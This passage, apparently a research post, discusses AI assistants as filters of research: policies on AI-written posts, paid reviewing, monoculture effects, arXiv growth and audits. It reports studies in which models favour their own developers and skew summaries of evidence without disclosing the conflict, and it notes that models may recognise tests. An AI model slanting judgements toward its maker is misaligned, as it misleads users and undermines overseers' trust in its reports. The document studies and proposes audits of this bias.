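One objection to rejecting AI-written first posts is that it also turns away newcomers with good ideas. Suppose a forum receives 500 first posts a month, of which 25 are worth reading, and AI wrote the text of 350, including ten of the good ones. Rejecting all 350 doubles the share worth reading from 5% to 10%. At ten minutes per post, it also cuts the moderators' work from 83 hours to 25. But it removes 40% of the good posts. Moderators may not notice this loss because they mostly see the hours they save, and the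 ten authors may never learn that their ideas were good.

One commenter on LessWrong's policy used Claude to turn their thoughts into more conventional prose. They reported that a comment written with its help got 13 upvotes, while one they wrote alone in the same discussion got only their own upvote. If a newcomer like this uses AI to avoid being ignored, their writing could be rejected for it.

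The rules can also affect established authors. One wrote on LessWrong that several of their popular posts would need the new label, and thought readers would take it as a sign to ignore the work. On the EA Forum, a user pointed out that someone could restate an AI's faulty reasoning in their own words and get no label, while a carefully checked argument that AI had helped to phrase would get one. Other users replied that they wanted to know whether they were talking to a person, however good the argument was.

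Labeling a post as AI-written tells readers who wrote the words. As evidence about the research, the label works like any other reputation cue. It is useful while most AI-written posts are poor, and becomes less useful as more good researchers write with AI.

People can also judge AI-written work without knowing its source. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered two AI-written proposals, chosen from 40, in the selection for Anthropic's fellowship. The selectors didn't know that AI had written them, and ranked one 37th out of 74 and the other last. Two proposals are only anecdotal evidence, but the selectors apparently turned down weak work without an AI detector. They could read every proposal because there were only 74.

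### Paying people to read

The Alignment journal's organisers want to make careful reading more common by paying reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 per review. Under one possible scheme, a reviewer would earn $600 for delivering a standard review of a 20-page paper a week early, and $1,500 for delivering an excellent review two weeks early and also writing a "reviewer abstract".

A reviewer abstract is a short public guide that covers an accepted paper's strengths and weaknesses, its relation to earlier work, and who should read it. It would help readers who don't know the author, and AI assistants could use it too. The organisers tried reviewer abstracts at ODYSSEY, a 2025 conference, and saw very little conflict between reviewers and authors.

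The Alignment journal also plans to use AI where people can easily check the result. A model would check new submissions for errors that an editor could confirm, and suggest reviewers from neighbouring fields. A bad suggestion would do little harm because the editor could ignore it. Editors would also see the results of AI-text detectors, but only as a reason to look more closely. Reviewers would probably get an AI report on the paper after submitting their own first report, so that it didn't influence their initial judgment.

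The organisers don't plan to apply the same caution to reputation. Under their tentative rules, reviewers would know from the start who wrote each paper, so unknown authors would lose the protection of blind review. Rejected papers would get no reviewer abstract, although their authors could publish the discussion with reviewers.

The journal could still change these plans. Even if they succeed, a journal that spends about $3,000 per paper on reviewers can't review everything people post on forums, so many authors will still turn to an assistant.

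### When a laboratory's model judges the laboratory

The companies that make the leading assistants also publish much of the best-known alignment research, and other research is about them. A user might ask Claude whether a preprint criticising Anthropic's safety methods is sound, or ask GPT about a paper that found a fault in GPT. No published experiment appears to have tested whether models judge research about their own makers fairly, but several studies have tested similar situations.

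In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) had 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Other models then scored how favourable each answer was on a scale from 0 to 1. Because some stories are worse than others, Finke and Casper compared the models with one another. Suppose Claude's answers average 0.50 for stories about Anthropic and 0.45 for stories about other companies, while other companies' models average 0.42 for both. Claude then favours Anthropic by 0.05. If the other models' answers had also averaged 0.05 higher for stories about Anthropic, the likely explanation would be that those stories were milder.

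On this measure, xAI's models favoured their maker by 0.15, DeepSeek's by 0.08, Anthropic's by 0.05 and OpenAI's by 0.04. Models from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no clear effect. The newest model from each of the first four companies showed the least favouritism. This may be a real improvement, or newer models may be better at recognising a test.

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) describes a related experiment in which a user considering a better-paid but duller job asked for studies on how much interesting work matters. Claude models described the research as more supportive of taking the job when the offer came from Anthropic than when the user would be leaving Anthropic. Both the choice of papers and the way Claude described them seemed to contribute to the difference. Claude Fable 5 often mentioned a possible conflict of interest when Anthropic was making the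 offer, but most models never mentioned any bias.

In another experiment, coding agents graded answers that all came from one model but were labelled as coming from different models. Claude Code gave higher grades to answers labelled Claude Opus 3 than to answers labelled GPT-4o, and OpenAI's Codex did the reverse on one of two sets of answers. Both also gave higher grades to answers labelled as coming from more capable models, so they favoured prestige as well as their own company's models. Telling the agents to be fair removed the bias from Claude Code but not from Codex. Betley and colleagues developed most of their tests on Claude, which may make Claude look worse than other models.

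A model could also lean against its own developer. When asked whether the AI boom would collapse, Gemini answered slightly more pessimistically when the user mentioned investing in Google than when they mentioned another company.

In their *LLM-REVal* experiment, Li and colleagues found that AI reviewers scored some human-written papers about limitations lower than human judges did. Much safety research is about limitations, so a model with no bias toward its maker might still mark down research that reports faults in AI systems, whichever company made them.

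A laboratory's model can also have a conflict of interest within a research project. In work by Chen and colleagues, Claude agents proposed the training methods, another copy of Claude checked them for cheating, and a third Claude model judged the open-ended tests. Rule-based benchmarks separately checked part of the work. But if Claude models tend to overlook the same problems, the copy checking for cheating may miss what the agents missed.

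Researchers could test whether models favour their makers by taking unpublished papers that report a fault in a language model and changing only that model's name, to Claude, GPT or Gemini. Half of the papers should contain a serious error in their methods. Each company's model would review every version. If Claude caught more of these errors when the paper criticised Claude than when it criticised GPT, and GPT did the opposite, each model's reviews would be favouring its own maker.

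## Many readers relying on the same few models

Epistemic gatekeeping means deciding which work other people notice, read and believe. Journal editors, referees and search engines have long done this for research, and an AI assistant does it too when it leaves a preprint off a reading list. If many researchers in a field use the same assistant, the preprint may be missing from most of their lists.

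### One mistake or five

Suppose that five readers follow a field, and each has a 0.8 chance of missing a particular good paper. If they judge independently, the chance that all five miss it is

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

If all five rely on one filter with the same error rate, they miss the paper whenever the filter does, so the chance is 0.80.

Each of the five readers is as accurate as before, finding about 20 of every 100 good papers. But independent readers find about 67 different papers between them, while readers who share a filter all find the same 20. The difference matters because one reader can be enough to bring a good preprint to others' attention, by citing it or telling colleagues about it.

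A bad paper is less likely to be recommended when readers share a filter. If each of the five readers has a 10% chance of wrongly recommending it, the chance that at least one does so is 41% when they judge independently and 10% when they share a filter. However, recommending a bad paper is easier to correct than overlooking a good one, because later readers can only judge the papers they see.

Models from different companies favour many of the same papers, but one model can give two users different answers. Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, asked five AI search systems yes-or-no questions and repeated them five minutes later. Even with randomness set to its minimum where possible, 9% to 27% of the answers changed. When many users ask, this variation gives a borderline paper several chances to appear, but it does little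 for a paper that the model consistently ranks low. A paper with a 1% chance of appearing in each answer has only about a 5% chance of reaching at least one of five users.

### When a more accurate ranking does harm

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that harm can result when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, even if the algorithm is more accurate than they are.

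In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can make its own ranking or use an algorithm's, which is more accurate but identical for both firms. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. The proof needs two conditions:

- **Preference for the first position.** Let π and σ be two independent, equally accurate rankings. When their first choices differ, π's first choice must be better on average than its second, or E[π₁ − π₂ | π₁ ≠ σ₁] > 0. The firm that chooses second then does better with a fresh ranking than with the runner-up from the ranking the first firm used.
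- **Preference for weaker competition.** The firm that chooses second must get a better candidate, on average, when the first firm's ranking was less accurate.

If both conditions hold, there is always some algorithm that is more accurate than the firms' own rankings and that each firm would adopt whatever the other did. Yet the two firms would hire better people in total if neither used it.

The same thing can happen to two prize committees that each choose one of three papers, worth 100, 50 and 0 points. In the Mallows model, one of the ranking models that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, a ranking's probability is multiplied by a fixed factor for each pair of papers it puts in the wrong order. Suppose that factor is 0.5 for the committees' own rankings and 0.46 for an assistant's. A committee then puts the best paper first 57% of the time, and the assistant 60%. The table shows the average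 value of the paper a committee chooses.

| This committee uses | Other committee uses its own ranking | Other committee uses the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Its own ranking | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| The assistant | 63.8 | 61.8 |

Each committee does better with the assistant, whether or not the other uses it. But when both use it, they average 61.8 points instead of 62.1, and the chance that the best paper wins neither prize rises from 11.6% to 12.7%.

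That loss is small, and so are the losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's numerical examples. One is about 4%, and another lowers each of three firms' results from 0.552 to 0.551. Everyone gains if the shared algorithm is accurate enough. In some ranking models, sharing an algorithm makes no difference, and in one of their simulations with 15 candidates it was better than judging independently. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) shows that the loss is limited in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare.

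The theorem applies best to prizes, grants and jobs, where one committee's choice is no longer available to the next. Two people can read the same preprint, so a more accurate assistant helps both. The field may still lose if both read that preprint and nobody reads another good one, but this follows from the five-reader example, not the theorem.

Averages also don't show who loses. Kleinberg and Raghavan note that a shared algorithm could reject the same applicants everywhere, which *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) calls outcome homogenization. An author overlooked by one committee gains little by trying another that uses the same ranking.

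### How many scientists use AI

In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists and found that nearly half used AI every day. The scientists said it saved them almost seven hours a week, most of which they spent on more research. They also reported a shift toward safer questions. Relying on the same few models to filter research could contribute to that shift, but so could a preference for questions that AI makes easy to study. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall points out that the researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, which may include too many frequent AI users.

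Daily use includes coding and writing, which don't involve choosing papers. But in a survey by the publisher Elsevier, 61% of respondents said they mainly used AI to find recent research, according to *Elsevier reports* in Cursor, a Dutch university's news site.

Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied messages from 1,819 scientists on a ChatGPT plan for academic researchers. Scientists exploring a new direction often asked the model what to investigate. 许 (2026) reported in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, a Chinese news report on the study, that more than a quarter used ChatGPT to assess manuscripts. In the same report, the research integrity consultant Elisabeth Bik warned that relying on AI for ideas could concentrate research on the same popular topics. The scientists in the study had signed up for the plan, so they probably use AI more than their colleagues.

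These figures show that many scientists consult AI, but not how many let the same model decide what they read. The companies are best placed to find out. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), for example, analyses 207,000 research sessions. A similar study could count how often an assistant recommends each paper and how many of the papers it recommends have no citations.

### More papers for the same human readers

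People have more reason to rely on AI assistants when there are too many papers for humans to read. The preprint server arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), arXiv's announcement of a new submission limit, reports these figures and says that the September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets. Since October 1, arXiv has limited each person to two papers a month. It calls the limit a stopgap while it improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

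Submissions rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4% more than in September, compared with an average monthly rise of about 3% over the previous two years. One month is too short to judge the author cap, but it shows no sign yet of slowing the growth.

Unlike most filters, the cap applies equally to a Nobel laureate and a student. But it may be harder on people who work alone. The blogger telescoper (2026) notes that a paper counts only against the person who submits it, so members of a large collaboration can take turns. Rejected submissions also count, so a newcomer whose paper the moderators turn down has used one of that month's two submissions. Avasthi (2026) objects that the amount of science entering the record now depends on how much time volunteers have rather than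 on how much science people are doing.

Peer review is under similar pressure. In *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, Jessica (2026) cites reports that a review cycle for language processing conferences received more than 17,000 papers, up from about 10,000 in the previous cycle. A machine learning journal that used to receive 500 submissions in about 60 days now receives that many in 19. Jessica adds that overloaded reviewers make more erratic decisions, which encourages people to submit sloppy papers hoping to get lucky.

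### From recommendation to citation and back

An assistant's recommendations could also affect later models. If a recommended paper gains readers and citations, its title will appear more often in the text companies use for training. The next model may then be more likely to memorize the title and recommend the paper. Researchers have measured only parts of this loop.

| Step | What researchers have measured | What remains an inference |
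|---|---|---|
| Citations affect what a model remembers | GPT-4.1 gave more accurate references for highly cited papers | That the citations themselves caused the difference |
| Memory and citation counts affect recommendations | Models suggested famous papers from memory and responded to swapped venues and citation counts | How strongly this affects today's assistants when they search |
| Recommendations affect reading and citation | Many researchers say they use AI to find papers | How many extra readers and citations a recommendation brings |
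| New citations affect the next model | Nothing directly | The whole step |

Whether the loop widens the gap between papers depends on how strongly the recommendations favour the more-cited paper. Suppose two equally good papers have 60 and 40 citations, and authors then cite one or the other 100 more times. If the new citations split in the same proportion as the old ones, the leader gets 60 and keeps its 60% share. If every author relies on an assistant that recommends papers in proportion to the square of their citations, the leader gets about 69, and its share rises to 65%. If only a quarter of authors rely on that assistant and the rest cite in proportion to existing citations, the leader's share rises to 61%.

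Models' reference lists have favoured highly cited papers more than people's lists have, so a growing gap is plausible. But the experiment with a growing pool of papers can't confirm that, because the researchers drew the papers for each prompt at random.

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) concludes that AI tools increase scientists' impact but narrow the focus of science. That fits the loop, but the paper is about AI tools in science generally, and fewer researchers used them then. *Charting a Course for AI in Science*, in Issues in Science and Technology, puts the share of researchers using them at 37% in 2024 and 58% in 2025. Research could also narrow for other reasons, such as scientists moving to topics with plenty of data.

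### The case for assistants

A few human gatekeepers decided what many researchers read long before AI assistants existed. Five researchers who read only the same famous journal will all miss a good paper that its editors reject, so comparing assistants only with five independent readers would be unfair. Mueller's finding that models share more errors than people do comes from reviews, in which each person was supposed to read the paper. People who choose what to read by journal or author may be much more alike than those reviewers.

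Assistants can also help people who have no well-read colleagues to ask. Even a biased guide to the literature can be an improvement for them. But an assistant could make individual researchers better informed while making the field as a whole less varied.

Two studies suggest that AI search looks beyond the most prominent websites. Kirsten and colleagues compared ordinary Google results with AI search on 4,706 queries. On average, 53% of the websites used by AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results, did not appear in Google's top ten results, and 27% did not appear in the top 100. About 85% of the sites AI Overviews used were among the million most visited, compared with 89% for ordinary results.

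*Navigating the Shift* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,000 requests for rankings of consumer products and services. The average overlap with Google's top ten websites ranged from 4% for GPT-4o to 15% for Perplexity, an AI search service. Overlap is the number of websites on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so two lists of ten that share two sites have an overlap of 2/18, or 11%.

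An assistant can cite a wide range of websites without giving obscure research a fair hearing. By these measures, it would look very diverse if it recommended ten famous papers from ten little-visited university websites, but would appear to rely on one popular site if it recommended ten uncited preprints from arXiv. Neither study included requests for papers. Even the science queries from Kirsten and colleagues were general questions about AI topics, such as "what is discrete search".

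AI assistants can differ from Google and still resemble one another. When Chen and colleagues asked about less familiar brands, the AI systems drew on a narrower set of websites, and their sources overlapped slightly more. In a test on consumer electronics, Claude 4.5 Sonnet took 1% of its sources from forums and social media, compared with 34% for Google. A similar pattern in research would hurt ideas that exist only as forum posts.

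An obscure paper might get a more consistent judgment from an assistant told to rely on the text it is given, provided that the search finds the paper. Chen and colleagues tested how GPT-4o ranked products or services using search extracts. When they swapped two names throughout the extracts, rankings changed by an average of 4.6 places for little-known names and 2.6 for popular ones, which suggests that the model relied more on the extracts when it knew less. But just shuffling the extracts changed the rankings by 4.2 and 2.3 places, so much of the difference was instability. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only the extracts, shuffling them moved little-known names by just 0.5 places.

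### What developers ask of their models

Developers can correct a shared error for all their users at once, and some publish rules for how their models should behave. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude asks the model to base its confidence on evidence and sound reasoning, even when that conflicts with the position of an official scientific body, and to be sceptical of content from unreliable websites. It also asks Claude to protect people's ability to think for themselves, because a model that talks to so many people could influence society far more than one person.

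In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI asked models to describe significant views fairly, especially those supported by reliable sources, and to give each view attention in proportion to its support. OpenAI also told them not to flatter users.

These principles don't settle how a model should treat an uncited preprint. Following the evidence favours reading the preprint and judging its argument, but looking for reliable sources and established support may favour a paper in a known journal, because a new idea has had no time to gain support. A model that considers a paper's venue isn't clearly breaking either company's rules.

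Anyone with access to a model can test part of its behaviour by changing a paper's author or venue, as many researchers have done. But outsiders usually can't see the training data or how the search system chose which papers to show the model. They also need a precise standard, such as "an author's name should change the average score by no more than 0.1 points", which is much easier to test than "use sound reasoning".

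### Audits and random attention

Developers could publish the results of such tests with each new model, including how much names, venues and citation counts affect its verdicts and how often it recommends uncited papers that are in the search index. The audits described in earlier sections show that such tests are practical, but not that publishing the results would lead companies to change their models.

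An audit should measure recommendations directly, because telling models to ignore prestige reduced their mentions of it more than its influence on what they recommended. It should also compare models with each other, because they could all ignore authors' names and still overlook the same papers.

Another remedy is to reserve some attention for randomly chosen work. Suppose a search service shows 100,000 reading lists a day and gives one place on each to a random new preprint. Over 30 days, that makes 3 million places, so if there are 40,000 preprints, each appears 75 times on average. If 2% of the users who see a preprint open it, each preprint gets one or two readers it might not otherwise have had.

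Most of those readers would see something they didn't want, so the service should choose at random only among papers on the right topic that pass a basic check. The case for this remedy is mainly theoretical. The philosopher Kevin Zollman, for example, argues in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) that a field benefits when some researchers keep pursuing approaches that look inferior at first. But random selection would also produce evidence, because researchers could compare the chosen papers with similar ones that weren't chosen and measure how many citations a recommendation brings, which is one of the missing steps in the feedback loop.

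### Testing how reviewers share an AI report

In *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review*, the economist Gans (2026) considers a journal that can give its two reviewers an AI report on each manuscript. The report may improve each review but also lead both reviewers to make the same mistakes. Gans argues that giving it to only one reviewer can work better than giving it to both or neither. A journal could test this by randomly varying who receives the report and comparing how much the reviewers disagree.

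For example, suppose a reviewer without the report rates papers with a typical error of 10 points. With the report, the reviewer's own error falls to 6 points, but the rating also picks up the report's error, which is typically 7 points. The total typical error is √(6² + 7²), or 9.2 points, so the report helps each reviewer. The table shows what happens to a pair of reviewers, assuming these errors are independent.

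| Who sees the report | Average squared difference between ratings | Typical error of the average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Neither reviewer | 200 | 7.1 points |
| One reviewer | 185 | 6.8 points |
| Both reviewers | 72 | 8.2 points |

The reviewers agree most when both see the report, but that is also when their average rating is least accurate. An editor who took agreement as a sign of accuracy would therefore show the report to both.

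The journal can detect this without knowing how good the papers are, because a paper's true quality cancels out when one rating is subtracted from the other. If D is the average squared difference, then

(Report's error)² = D(one) − [D(neither) + D(both)] / 2 = 185 − (200 + 72) / 2 = 49

The square root is 7, the report's typical error.

Private use of AI would make the experiment less reliable, because some reviewers in the "neither" group would have an AI report anyway. At ICML 2026, many reviewers broke a ban on language models. *AI's latest casualty* reports that the conference rejected about 500 submissions after catching roughly 500 of these reviewers.

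UC Davis' *Fighting Fire with Fire* argues that journals can't keep AI out of peer review, so they should run their own AI system at the start. That would make the use of AI visible and easier to audit, but it would also put all of a journal's submissions through one filter. If many journals bought the same system, a paper rejected because of a mistake at one could be rejected for the same mistake at the next. Gans's analysis suggests that a journal's own AI report could still improve reviews if it replaced private tools that already made similar errors.

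Withholding the AI's report until reviewers have finished may not keep their judgments independent. Gans points out that reviewers who know which issues the AI will check may change what they examine. The Alignment journal's plan to share an AI report only after a reviewer's first report could have this problem. A reviewer who expects the AI to check the statistics might skip them, and then nobody would catch an error that the AI missed.
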